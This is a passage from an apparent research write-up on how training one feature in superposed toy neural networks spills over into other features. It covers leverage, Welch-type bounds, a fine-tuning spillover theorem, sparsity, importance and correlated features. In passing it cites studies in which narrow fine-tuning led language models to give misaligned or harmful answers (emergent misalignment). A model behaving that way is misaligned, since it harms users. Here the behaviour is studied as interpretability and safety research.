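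Lengthening a feature's direction does not remove the constraint either. *Kernel quadrature with DPPs* (2019) proves that multiplying a direction's squared length by 1 + ρ changes its leverage from ℓ to (1 + ρ)ℓ/(1 + ρℓ). Doubling the length of W_1 in the pentagon raises its leverage from 0.4 to 0.73, and the leverage stays below 1 however long W_1 becomes.

### Gradient descent can miss a clean update

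The test covers every possible change to the weights, but gradient descent makes only one of them. For example, two features in a plane with W_1 = (0.8, 0) and W_2 = (0.6, 0.8) both have leverage 1, because neither vector is a multiple of the other, although their overlap is 0.48. A gradient step on feature 1's error alone, with η = 0.1 and feature 1 active at full strength, lengthens W_1 without changing its direction. This raises feature 1's readout from 0.640 to 0.735, but it also raises feature 2's from 0.480 to 0.515.

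A clean update reaches the same 0.735 by lengthening W_1 and turning it almost three degrees away from W_2, which keeps feature 2's readout at 0.480. Gradient descent doesn't produce this update because the loss doesn't include feature 2's error, and lengthening W_1 without turning it is the fastest way to reduce feature 1's error. A gradient step on one feature's error is clean only if that feature is orthogonal to all the others, which is a much stricter condition than lying outside their span.

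A clean update can also require a large change to the weights. If two unit-length directions are 10 degrees apart, both still have leverage 1, but only a small part of W_1 is perpendicular to W_2. Raising G_11 by 0.1 with a clean update moves W_1 by 0.187, while doing so by lengthening W_1 moves it by 0.049. As the angle between the directions approaches zero, the clean update's distance rises toward 0.316, more than six times the distance required by lengthening.

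### Exceptions and what they cost

The test applies to readouts before the ReLU, with fixed biases and no spare dimensions. Relaxing any of these conditions makes it possible to avoid the spillover.

A ReLU hides any change that leaves its input negative. When only feature 1 of an antipodal pair is active, lengthening W_1 by 10% moves feature 2's readout from −1 to −1.1, but the output stays 0. The change appears in the output when both features are active. With feature 2 at full strength and feature 1 at half strength, feature 2's output falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If the features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, both are active in one of every 400 inputs. The change would appear far more often if the features tended to occur together.

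Shi and colleagues give another arrangement in which the ReLU removes all interference on inputs with one active feature. Three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so every overlap is −0.5. The pentagon also has positive overlaps, and lengthening W_1 must raise at least one of them if features 2 to 5 keep length 1, even if the negative overlaps can change freely. To keep the positive overlaps among those four features from rising, the three angles between neighbours must stay at 72 degrees or more. That leaves at most 144 degrees for the two angles on either side of W_1, so at least one of them is 72 degrees or less, and the false reading of the neighbour on that side must rise as W_1 gets longer.

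Raising the target's bias doesn't change any other feature's readout, but it adds the same amount to the target's readout on every input. If b_1 goes from 0 to 0.1 in the pentagon, feature 1's readout is 0.1 when nothing is active, which happens 77% of the time at 95% sparsity. A bias that starts out negative can rise somewhat before the output on empty inputs exceeds zero. In the adjusted pentagon with biases of −0.282, raising b_1 by 0.1 keeps that output at zero, but the false reading of feature 1 when a neighbour is active goes from 0.141 to 0.241. Raising the bias also doesn't have the same effect as strengthening the direction, because it adds as much to a faint feature as to a strong one.

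An unused hidden dimension removes the constraint. If the pentagon sits in a three-dimensional hidden space, changing W_1 from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.458) raises G_11 to 1.21 and leaves the rest of G unchanged. W_1 now lies outside the span of the other directions, so later increases can also leave the other entries unchanged. However, the dimension is no longer free. If feature 2 later uses it in the same way, its overlap with feature 1 rises from 0.309 to 0.519.

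Plain gradient descent never makes this update. The step for the tied model is ΔW = −ηW(xδᵀ + δxᵀ), so every direction moves by a combination of the existing directions, and an empty dimension stays empty. Random starting weights normally avoid that problem because they have some component in every dimension. But the results of Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training then leaves few spare dimensions.

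### A lower bound for fine-tuning

The rank test requires a complete list of feature directions, which nobody has for a language model. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, instead use the gradients of the model's output, which anyone with the weights can calculate. They ask when fine-tuning on a few examples must change the model's outputs on a different set of evaluation inputs. Their "spillover loss" is half the average squared change in those outputs, so it measures spillover between inputs, whereas the toy-model calculations measure it between features.

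Take a model with a single output. For each input x, let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A small weight change Δ changes the output on x by g(x)·Δ. The fine-tuning tangent space, T, is the set of weight changes that are linear combinations of the gradients on the fine-tuning examples. With N examples, T has at most N dimensions, which is usually far fewer than the number of weights. The first step of gradient descent lies in T because it is a sum of those gradients, each multiplied by an error.

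The tangent-space overlap γ measures how much movement within T affects the output on the evaluation inputs. Each unit vector v in T has an average value of (g(x)·v)² over the evaluation inputs, and γ² is the smallest of these averages. If γ is above zero, moving in any direction in T changes the output on some of the evaluation inputs.

The theorem is that when gradient descent on squared error fits the fine-tuning examples, and the weights move only a little,

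spillover loss ≥ c (γ‖r‖/σ)²

Here r is the list of errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, σ is the most that a unit-length weight change can alter the list of outputs on those examples, and c is a fixed constant. The bound grows with the overlap and with the size of the correction needed on those examples.

The proof for a linear model, f(x) = θ·x, starts from the gradient of the output, which is x. This gradient stays fixed during training, so every step of gradient descent lies in T, and so does the total weight change, Δ. To fit the examples, Δ must change their outputs by −r. A weight change of length 1 can change those outputs by at most σ, so the length of Δ is at least ‖r‖/σ. Because Δ lies in T, the average squared change in output on the evaluation inputs is at least γ²‖Δ‖². The spillover loss is half that average, so it is at least ½(γ‖r‖/σ)².

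For example, suppose the only fine-tuning input is (1, 0), its output needs to rise by 1, and the only evaluation input is (0.6, 0.8). Gradient descent ends at Δ = (1, 0), which changes the evaluation output by 0.6. Here γ = 0.6 and ‖r‖ = σ = 1, so the bound is ½ × 0.36 = 0.18, which equals the true spillover loss.

In this example, the update Δ = (1, −0.75) also raises the fine-tuning output by 1, but it leaves the evaluation output unchanged because 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Gradient descent doesn't find this update because it isn't in T. So when Awasthi and colleagues describe spillover as unavoidable, they mean unavoidable for gradient descent from the pre-trained weights. The rank test gives a stronger impossibility result because it covers every training method, but it applies only where the hidden space is full and the directions are known.

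In nonlinear models, the gradients change as the weights move, so later steps can leave T, and the output no longer changes in exact proportion to the weights. Awasthi and colleagues show that both deviations shrink faster than the main effect as the initial errors get smaller. The theorem therefore holds when those errors are small enough compared with γ and with how fast the gradients change.

The proof also shows why keeping the weights close to their starting values isn't enough to prevent spillover. The weights must move by some minimum amount to fit the examples, and the bound comes from that minimum.

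### Testing the bound

Awasthi and colleagues tested these ideas on synthetic data with a linear model and a small network that had one attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors. They trained each model on 5,000 examples from two populations, A and B, then fine-tuned it on examples from A with shifted labels and measured how much its outputs on B changed. They averaged each result over 40 trials.

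In the first experiment, the vectors in each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared between zero and six basis directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change on B was as follows:

| Model | No shared directions | All directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention and multilayer perceptron | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

Spillover grew about 60-fold in the linear model and 24-fold in the other model. The distance between the populations can't explain this growth, because both populations have a mean of zero. The expected squared distance between a random point in A and one in B is therefore the same however many directions the subspaces share.

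The second experiment tested distance more directly. The populations had the same average and varied equally in all directions, but B's variance was up to 80 times that of A. Spillover increased as B spread farther from the fine-tuning examples. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that distance in input space doesn't predict spillover, which is right in the sense that distant inputs aren't safe. But this experiment also made the inputs in B larger, and in a linear model, doubling an input doubles the change in its output. In the paper's formula for the linear case, the bound is proportional to B's variance. The first experiment is better evidence that distance doesn't predict spillover, because the inputs stayed the same size.

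Neither experiment rules out measures that compare directions inside a model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that cosine distance between a language model's hidden activations predicted which prompts would draw misaligned answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Cosine distance is closely related to the input overlap in the rule for a linear layer, but it ignores the length of the activations.

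Awasthi and colleagues also added a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights. In the attention model with 100 fine-tuning examples, the penalty substantially reduced this movement, but spillover remained large when the subspaces overlapped heavily. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, while all these runs used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step, so they test the idea somewhat outside the theorem's assumptions.

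### Where the bound stops

The theorem applies to squared error, but language models usually train on cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct next word. The proof relies on gradient descent fitting the examples exactly after moving the weights a short distance. With cross-entropy, a model can keep reducing the loss by making the correct word ever more likely, so the weights may never reach an endpoint to measure.

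The assumption of small movement may be reasonable for some fine-tuning. Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, argue that when fine-tuning penalizes movement, outputs keep changing in proportion to the change in the weights. When training goes further, low overlap at the start is weak evidence that overlap will stay low. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that updates that begin orthogonal to a model's safety-critical directions don't stay orthogonal under gradient descent.

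Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming their explanation in language models will need more detailed experiments. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence by comparing the gradients of code examples with those of unrelated harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. The measurements were taken after fine-tuning had made the models misaligned, whereas the theorem uses the gradients at the start.

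The bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because γ is a worst case over all directions in T. Suppose we add a second fine-tuning input, (0, 1), to the small example above, and its output is already correct. Gradient descent still ends at Δ = (1, 0), and the spillover loss is still 0.18. But T is now the whole plane, which includes a direction perpendicular to the evaluation input, so γ is zero and the bound is too.

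Something similar happens in the linear experiment with 32 examples. Five vectors near a six-dimensional subspace have only 30 dimensions of signal, so a 32-dimensional tangent space must include directions that contain only the small noise added to the data. When the two subspaces are identical, γ² can't be much larger than the variance of that noise, even though the measured spillover was highest in that case. A small γ is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning will be contained. A linear model with known labels doesn't require the worst case, because the examples determine Δ, and the average of (g(x)·Δ)² over the evaluation inputs gives the spillover exactly.

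## Estimating the size of the spillover from geometry, sparsity and importance

The spillover from a training step may be very small even when it is unavoidable. The feature directions determine how far the other readouts move before the ReLU. How often features are active determines how much of that movement reaches the output, and the importance weights determine whether the loss penalizes it.

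### Feature dimensionality

Relative spillover is the sum of the squared changes in the other readouts, divided by the squared change in the target's own readout. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't depend on the learning rate as long as the step is small.

Suppose feature i is active alone at full strength, and a step makes W_i longer by a small fraction ε while every reading direction stays fixed. The target's own readout changes by εG_ii and the readout of feature j changes by εG_ij, so the relative spillover is

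Σ_{j≠i} G_ij² / G_ii²

This ratio depends only on feature dimensionality, the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself, which Elhage and colleagues introduced:

D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j G_ij²

The sum in the denominator includes the feature's overlap with itself, G_ii = ‖W_i‖². Dividing the denominator by the numerator and subtracting the feature's own term gives

relative spillover = 1/D_i − 1

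With tied weights, the target's own readout changes by 2εG_ii instead, while the other changes stay the same, so the relative spillover is (1/D_i − 1)/4.

For the pentagon, D_i = 2/5, which gives 1.5 with fixed reading directions and 0.375 with tied weights. The earlier example, in which W_1 became 10% longer, gives 0.34 rather than 0.375 because it includes the ε² term that the formula drops.

Relative spillover also depends on the length of the target feature's vector, W_i. Halving W_i halves each of its overlaps with other features but cuts G_ii to a quarter, so the relative spillover becomes four times as large. With fixed reading directions, a pentagon feature has a relative spillover of 1.5 at full length and 6 at half length. Training that strengthens a weakly stored feature therefore causes high spillover relative to the gain at first, and this ratio falls as W_i gets longer.

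When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the values of D_i clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular arrangement of directions. The table converts these fractions to relative spillover, assuming every direction has length 1. Its last column divides the total for fixed reading directions among the other features.

| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | D_i | Relative spillover, reading fixed | Relative spillover, tied | How the fixed-reading total divides |
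|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 in 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 to the opposite feature |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 to each of two |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/9 to each of three |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 2/5 | 3/2 | 3/8 | 0.095 to each of two neighbours, 0.655 to each of the two farther features |
| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | 3/8 | 5/3 | 5/12 | 0.648 to each of two, 0.111 to each of three, 0.019 to each of two |

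A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one turned 45 degrees relative to the other. The figures in the table are for a cube with one face twisted this way, which gives D_i = 3/8 exactly.

The number of features affected is a poor guide to the total spillover. A tetrahedron feature moves three other readouts but has the smallest total in the table, while an antipodal feature moves only one and has a total three times as large.

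The sign of each overlap also matters, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron, every overlap is negative, so no spillover reaches the output when the target is the only active feature. In the pentagon, positive overlaps account for 0.19 of the total of 1.5, and in the antiprism for 0.26 of 1.67, so the ReLU still removes most of the spillover.

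### A minimum set by the number of features

All five totals equal n/m − 1, where n is the number of features in the arrangement and m is the number of dimensions. For example, the pentagon's total is 5/2 − 1 = 3/2. No arrangement of n directions in m dimensions can have an average total below n/m − 1.

The proof needs only two facts about leverage from the rank test. D_i is never larger than the leverage ℓ_i, and the leverages add up to at most m. The average of D_i over n stored features is therefore at most m/n. The average of a set of reciprocals is never smaller than the reciprocal of their average. (For the numbers 1/2 and 1, the reciprocals average 1.5, while the reciprocal of the average is 1.33.) The average of 1/D_i is thus at least n/m, and

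average of (1/D_i − 1) ≥ n/m − 1

For directions of length 1, this is a form of the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues derive from the eigenvalues of G. The leverage argument shows that the bound also holds for unequal lengths. With tied weights, the minimum is a quarter as large.

If the number of features per dimension is fixed, a new arrangement can at best redistribute this minimum. Four features in a plane can form two perpendicular antipodal pairs. Each feature then has a relative spillover of 1, all of it onto its opposite. They can also point at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Each feature's total is still 1, but it is split equally between two other features, and three of the four overlapping pairs have positive overlap. Both arrangements meet the bound exactly, but only the antipodal pairs keep all the spillover out of the output when one feature is active.

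Uneven arrangements can exceed the minimum total spillover. Three features arranged as an equilateral triangle in a plane each have a relative spillover of 1/2, for a total of 1.5. If one feature instead has its own dimension and the other two form an antipodal pair, the values are 0, 1 and 1. The first feature's spillover falls by 1/2, but the total rises to 2.

In high dimensions, even random directions come close to the bound. The average squared overlap between two random unit-length directions is 1/m, so each feature's squared overlaps with the others sum to about (n − 1)/m, which exceeds the minimum by less than 1. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap between random directions is about 0.03, and each feature's sum is about 10, compared with a minimum of 9.

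The relative spillover of 9 here is spread over almost 10,000 readouts. Relative spillover is the same whether one readout changes as much as the target or 10,000 each change by 1% as much. If later computation depends on individual readouts crossing a threshold, the small changes may have no effect. If it adds up many readouts whose changes share a sign, the effect could be large.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested how overlap varies with width, m. They trained toy models on features that occurred with unequal frequencies, and used an extra term in the optimizer to control how many features the models stored. When the models stored nearly all of them, the more frequent features tended to have vectors longer than 1, and their average squared overlap matched the Welch value, which is close to 1/m. This well-separated group could contain roughly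 m²/2 features. The rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps.

Liu and colleagues then measured the matrix that turns hidden vectors into scores for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), treating each token's row as a feature direction. They examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After scaling the rows to length 1, they found that the average squared overlap between rows again fell roughly as 1/m.

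If the vocabulary stays the same, doubling the width therefore roughly halves both the average squared overlap and the minimum total. With 50,000 tokens and 2,000 dimensions, the minimum is 24 and a typical overlap is about 0.022. But a wider model may also store more features in its other layers, so n/m may not fall there.

The 1/m pattern is weak evidence about how training arranges features, because random directions follow it too. It is also an average, so a few closely related features could have large overlaps without changing it much. Those features would receive far more spillover than the average predicts.

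### Sparsity and visible spillover

The calculations so far assume that the target is active alone, so they leave out how often spillover changes the output. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a pair of overlapping features can interfere. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, and the model must avoid reading the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model must read each at its correct strength.

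If two features are each active independently with probability p, exactly one is active on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of inputs and both are active on a fraction p². At p = 0.05, these fractions are 9.5% and 0.25%. If both features become ten times rarer, alternating interference becomes about ten times rarer and simultaneous interference becomes a hundred times rarer.

These frequencies affect positive and negative overlaps differently. Suppose a small step lengthens W_i by a fraction ε, all directions have length 1, and all biases are zero. If G_ij is positive, feature j's output changes whenever feature i is active, whether or not feature j is. The average of x_i² for an active feature is 1/3, so the average squared change over all inputs is

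ε²G_ij² p/3

If G_ij is negative, the output of j changes only when both features are active and x_j is large enough to keep the readout of j above zero. That requires x_j > |G_ij|x_i. Averaging over the two strengths gives

ε²G_ij² p² (1/3 − |G_ij|/4)

In the pentagon at p = 0.05, a feature spills over about seven times as much on average into a neighbour's output as into a farther feature's, even though its squared overlap with the farther feature is about seven times larger. This is because the large negative overlap with the farther feature affects the output only when both features are active.

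Sparsity reduces false readings across the whole dataset, but not on inputs where the target feature is active. If a gradient step makes feature 1 more likely to trigger a false reading of feature 2, the problem recurs whenever feature 1 is active, however rare that is. Collisions, by contrast, require a second active feature, so sparsity makes them rarer even among inputs that contain the target.

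Gurnee and colleagues add that false readings should matter less for binary features than for continuous ones. If a feature is always either 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 can reject a false reading of 0.31, even after a training step raises it to 0.34. If the feature can take any value between 0 and 1, a reading of 0.34 could also mean that the feature is weakly present.

### Why sparser features overlap more

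Sparsity also changes the geometry, in the opposite direction. When collisions are rare, storing more features becomes worthwhile even though they overlap more. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with one hidden dimension and two binary features, each independently present with probability p. If the model stores only one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, it makes an error whenever the other is present, so the expected squared error is p. If it stores both as an antipodal pair, it makes errors only when both are present, because their contributions cancel and both features read 0. The expected squared error is then 2p², which is lower than p whenever p is below one half.

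The five-feature model of Elhage and colleagues also went through this stage. It stored two features as an orthogonal pair on dense data, four as two antipodal pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90%. With fixed reading directions and ideal lengths, the relative spillover of a stored feature is 0 in the first arrangement, 1 in the second and 1.5 in the third. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same trend using the matrix of overlaps, whose off-diagonal entries become substantial as compression increases.

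We can apply the formulas for visible spillover to these arrangements to see which effect is larger. The table assumes equal importance, directions of length 1, zero biases and tied weights, and treats each pair of features separately. The third column compares the squared changes in the other outputs with the change in the target's own output when the target is active alone. The fourth multiplies that ratio by p, the chance that the target is active.

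| Chance of being active, p | Arrangement | Relative spillover after the ReLU, on inputs with the target | The same, averaged over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Two antipodal pairs | 1.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.10 | Pentagon | 6.1% | 0.61% |
| 0.05 | Pentagon | 5.4% | 0.27% |
| 0.01 | Pentagon | 4.9% | 0.05% |

The change from pairs to a pentagon more than doubles the average visible spillover, even though each feature is active half as often. Once the pentagon has formed, further sparsity reduces the average. But on inputs that contain the target, the spillover levels off just below 5%, because the two neighbours always overlap positively with it. A negative bias would lower all the pentagon's figures by removing some of these false readings.

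In the models with 10,000 features that Guo and colleagues trained, the width needed to store every feature was roughly proportional to Ē log(n/Ē), where Ē is the average number of active features per input. At a fixed width, sparser data therefore lets a model store more features until it stores all n. After that, greater sparsity can't raise n/m.

Their formula gives the variance of the noise in a readout as the number of active stored features, times the average squared activation, times the smallest possible average squared overlap between stored features. If the model stores r features in m dimensions, that overlap is (r − m)/(m(r − 1)). This is about 1/(2m) with two features per dimension and about 0.9/m with ten, which is already close to the limit of 1/m. The number of active features, however, can keep falling as features become sparser.

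These results are for features that are all equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues also started with a regular pentagon whose features were each active 5% of the time and varied the frequency of one feature. The other directions moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, with no direction for the rare feature.

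Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger models. When a model stores many features per dimension, the sum of a feature's squared overlaps is approximately 1/ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is its leverage after scaling all directions to length 1, so a feature with twice the leverage has about half the relative spillover. More frequent features had higher leverage and received less noise.

In both large toy-model studies, frequent features had smaller overlaps. Liu and colleagues found that these features also had longer directions, while Guo and colleagues found slightly shorter ones. The training setups differed, because Liu and colleagues' models with the most superposition had an extra term that pulled lengths toward 1. Since relative spillover depends on length as well as angle, it can't be predicted exactly from frequency alone.

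### Importance and the correction of false readings

The importance weights determine whether a training step increases or decreases a positive overlap. Suppose two features have G_ij > 0 and zero biases, and only feature i is active, with strength a. Its error signal is δ_i = I_i a(G_ii − 1). Feature j's output should be 0 but is aG_ij, so its error signal is δ_j = I_j aG_ij.

From the general update, the two directions change by

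ΔW_i = −ηa(2δ_i W_i + δ_j W_j)  and  ΔW_j = −ηaδ_j W_i

To first order, the overlap changes by ΔW_i·W_j + W_i·ΔW_j. Substituting the error signals gives

ΔG_ij = ηa²G_ij [2I_i(1 − G_ii) − I_j(G_ii + G_jj)]

The overlap therefore grows only if

2I_i(1 − G_ii) > I_j(G_ii + G_jj)

The left side comes from strengthening feature i, and it shrinks to zero as G_ii approaches 1. The right side comes from the penalty on feature j's false reading. The activity a affects the size of the step but not its direction.

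For equal importance and G_jj = 1, the overlap grows only while G_ii is below 1/3 (a length of 0.58). So a weakly stored feature first gains overlap with its neighbour and later loses it, even when the loss counts both errors from the start. At a length of 0.8, where G_ii = 0.64, the overlap grows only if feature j has less than 44% of feature i's importance. At G_ii = 0.9, the limit is about 11%.

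If I_j = 0, the right side is zero and the overlap grows whenever G_ii < 1. This happens in narrow training on one feature, where nothing opposes the spillover. An importance of zero means that errors on feature j do not affect the training loss, even if a false reading of it would be harmful when people use the model.

A third feature can weaken the correction. In the earlier pentagon example, with G_11 = 0.64 and equal importances, the two-feature formula gives a first-order fall in G_12 of 0.023, but the actual first-order fall was 0.003. Feature 5 also had a false reading, and correcting it pushed W_1 away from W_5 and toward W_2, which added 0.020 back to G_12. The condition describes the conflict between two features, but in crowded arrangements the final change also depends on the others.

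The correction stops when the ReLU outputs zero, which happens if the overlap is negative or a negative bias pushes the false reading below zero.

The same terms help explain why important features tend to have directions that overlap less with those of other features. Suppose features i and j are both at full length and are active with probabilities p_i and p_j. The force that reduces their overlap is proportional to I_j on examples of i and to I_i on examples of j, so the combined force is proportional to p_i I_j + p_j I_i. Positive overlap can persist most easily when both features are rare and unimportant, because the combined force is weakest then.

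Collisions between features with negative overlap also favour important features. For example, three binary features with importances 3, 1 and 1 can be represented in two dimensions by giving one feature its own dimension and making the other two an antipodal pair. When both members of the pair are active, they cancel and both outputs are 0. The expected loss from these collisions is 2p² if the two less important features are paired, and 4p² if the most important feature is paired with one of the others. The loss is therefore lower when the most important feature has its own dimension, where its relative spillover is zero.

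Shi and colleagues describe an earlier result by Adam Scherlis and others that extends this reasoning to many features. In a toy model with a quadratic activation, the best solution gives the most important features their own dimensions, makes features of intermediate importance share dimensions, and omits the least important ones. If each feature x has a mean of zero, sharing is worthwhile only if the ratio E[x⁴]/E[x²]² exceeds 3, where E denotes an average. The ratio is 1/p for a feature that equals +1 or −1 with total probability p and is otherwise 0, so sharing is worthwhile only if such a feature is active less than a third of the time.

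The protection weakens as data becomes sparser. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 30% less important than the one before. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions first, but at high sparsity even the most important features shared them. Importance therefore predicts which features have the least spillover more reliably than it predicts which have none.

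Overlap is symmetric, so a feature whose direction overlaps little with others neither causes nor receives much spillover through that direction. In the toy model, we should expect most spillover to pass between less important features. Fine-tuning to strengthen a trait that mattered little during the original training would then be riskier than strengthening one that mattered a lot, and the affected features would also tend to be minor.

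### Correlated and mutually exclusive features

The results so far assume independent features. When features tend to occur together or exclude each other, these correlations affect which other readouts change when one feature gets stronger.

Elhage and colleagues trained models on two pairs of features in two dimensions, with the members of each pair always active or inactive together. The models placed the members of each pair at right angles, because a negative overlap would cause a collision every time they were active, and a positive overlap would inflate both readings.

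A larger model had ten hidden dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features. Directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. If one set contained animal features such as "fur" and "ears", and the other contained building features such as "windows" and "doors", strengthening "fur" would leave "ears" almost unchanged but move the readouts of the building features. The Welch bound implies that the average relative spillover in such a model is at least 1 with fixed reading directions. Nearly all of this spillover goes to unrelated features.

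When orthogonal directions did not fit, the models placed correlated features side by side. Three correlated pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair adjacent. In a regular hexagon, a feature's overlap with its partner is 0.5. Strengthening the feature raises its partner's readout half as much as its own if reading directions stay fixed, or a quarter as much with tied weights. But the partner accounts for only 0.25 of the total squared spillover of 2. The feature directly opposite accounts for 1, and the other three account for 0.25 each.

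On denser data, some correlated pairs of features merged into a single direction. The model then stores what the two features have in common and loses the difference between them. With fixed reading directions, strengthening what one feature writes raises both readouts equally, whatever the input.

Elhage and colleagues found the opposite preference for features that never occur together. Two pairs of mutually exclusive features in two dimensions formed antipodal pairs, so strengthening one feature lowers the readout of its opposite. The ReLU sets that negative readout to zero, and the change never affects the opposite feature while it is active, because the two are never active together. With fixed reading directions, an antipodal pair has a relative spillover of 1 before the ReLU, but none of it reaches the output on this data. It can reach the output if the model later receives inputs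 in which both features are present.

Text contains many features of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "social security" and "prime factors" can't both end at the same word, so a model can store a vast number of such phrases without collisions. In early layers of Pythia models, they found neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases, and showed that combining a few of them identifies "social security" almost perfectly.

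Natural data has richer correlations than these pairs and sets. Prieto and colleagues studied when positive overlap between related features becomes the better arrangement. If a few broad patterns explain most of the variation in the data, a model can store those patterns and use the correlations to reconstruct individual features. This also requires much smaller weights. If the model instead stores n features separately and relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about n. Storing m broad patterns requires a total of only m. Narrow hidden layers therefore favour storing the broad patterns, and so does weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

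One experiment tested the effect of width with 12 features whose correlations followed a cycle, like the months of a year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU model arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in antipodal pairs, and with 12, every feature had its own dimension.

Changing the geometry changes which features the spillover affects. Suppose 12 equal-length directions represent the months and lie evenly around a circle. With fixed reading directions, each has a relative spillover of 12/2 − 1 = 5. Strengthening "January" raises "December" and "February" by 87% as much as "January" itself, raises "November" and "March" by 50% as much, and lowers "July" by as much as "January" rises. If the directions instead form six antipodal pairs, the relative spillover is 1, and the only other readout that changes is the opposite month's.

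In Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia models, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the hidden layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. Groups of words also separated at different widths. As the hidden layer grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals still overlapped. In such a model, a training step on "January" would barely affect the other months, but a step on one numeral would still move the rest.

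Words related to the Beatles show how much a feature can depend on this overlap. The model reconstructed "Beatles" or a band member's surname poorly when that was the only word in the input, but in real passages it captured more than half of the variation in each of these words. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. Negative biases and the ReLU kept related words from producing a false "Beatles" reading when the word was absent.

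This protection depends on the balance between the overlaps and the biases. If narrow training strengthened the feature for one surname, the readout of "Beatles" would rise in every passage with that surname, even those that never mention the band. If the bias stayed the same, a readout that used to fall just below zero could become positive. This spillover could be harder to notice than a false reading of something unrelated, because it would look like a reasonable association between related ideas.

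Ivanov and colleagues distinguish these two sources of overlap, calling it incidental when unrelated features share space because they rarely occur together, and structural when features share it because of how they are related. Spillover from incidental overlap reaches features that may be unrelated to the target, while spillover from structural overlap reaches associated features.

Correlations between features also affect whether we can predict, before training a model, which readouts will receive the spillover. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the overlaps between the same features across ten training runs for each type of data. With uncorrelated inputs, the correlation between the overlaps in two runs averaged 0.17 to 0.18. It was 0.25 to 0.47 when the inputs had paired correlations, and 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations connected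 all of them. For independent features, the random starting weights therefore largely determine the recipients, so we have to inspect the trained model to identify them. When correlations connect all the features, the data alone gives a good indication of the recipients.

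## Following the spillover over many training steps

The estimates so far describe a single small step. A fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each step changes the directions that determine the effect of the next. Multiplying a one-step estimate by the number of steps can therefore give the wrong size for the spillover, and sometimes the wrong sign.

Extrapolating from the first step gives the wrong size for the spillover even in the simplest case. In the pentagon with W_1 shortened to 0.8, the first step of training on feature 1's error alone with η = 0.1 raises each neighbour's overlap with feature 1 by 0.018. Ten steps of that size would take the overlap from 0.247 to about 0.425, but calculating each step exactly gives only 0.308. The error shrinks as W_1 approaches length 1, so the steps get smaller and the overlap can't pass 0.309. That ceiling depends on the training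 target. With a target reading of 2 instead of 1, the overlap would rise to 0.437.

### Joint and narrow training

For an example where the sign goes wrong, take two features in a plane, each with a direction of length 0.5, at 60 degrees to each other. Their overlap is 0.125. Narrow training presents feature 1 alone at full strength and counts only its own error. Joint training presents each feature alone in turn and counts both errors every time. Adding the two joint gradients gives, to first order,

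ΔG = 4η(G − G²)

For small steps, this equation and the one for narrow training both have exact solutions. The table shows how the overlap changes during training, with time measured as the number of steps times η.

| Training time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, narrow training | 0.125 | 0.172 | 0.211 | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| Overlap, joint training | 0.125 | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.042 | 0 |

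On the first step, joint training raises the overlap faster than narrow training does, by 0.25η compared with 0.19η, because it strengthens both features. The false readings are still small, so correcting them has little effect. Once the two features' squared lengths add up to more than 1, the corrections outweigh the growth and the overlap falls to zero. Narrow training never corrects feature 2's false reading, so the overlap doubles and stays there.

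A plane can hold only two orthogonal features, so joint training can't remove the overlaps among the pentagon's five. It settles where the pushes from different examples cancel. With biases fixed at zero and each feature presented alone at full strength, they cancel when every direction has length 0.916. The overlap between features 1 and 2 is then 0.259. Examples of features 1 and 2 each push it down by 0.176η per step, examples of features 3 and 5 each push it up by the same amount, and examples of feature 4 don't affect it.

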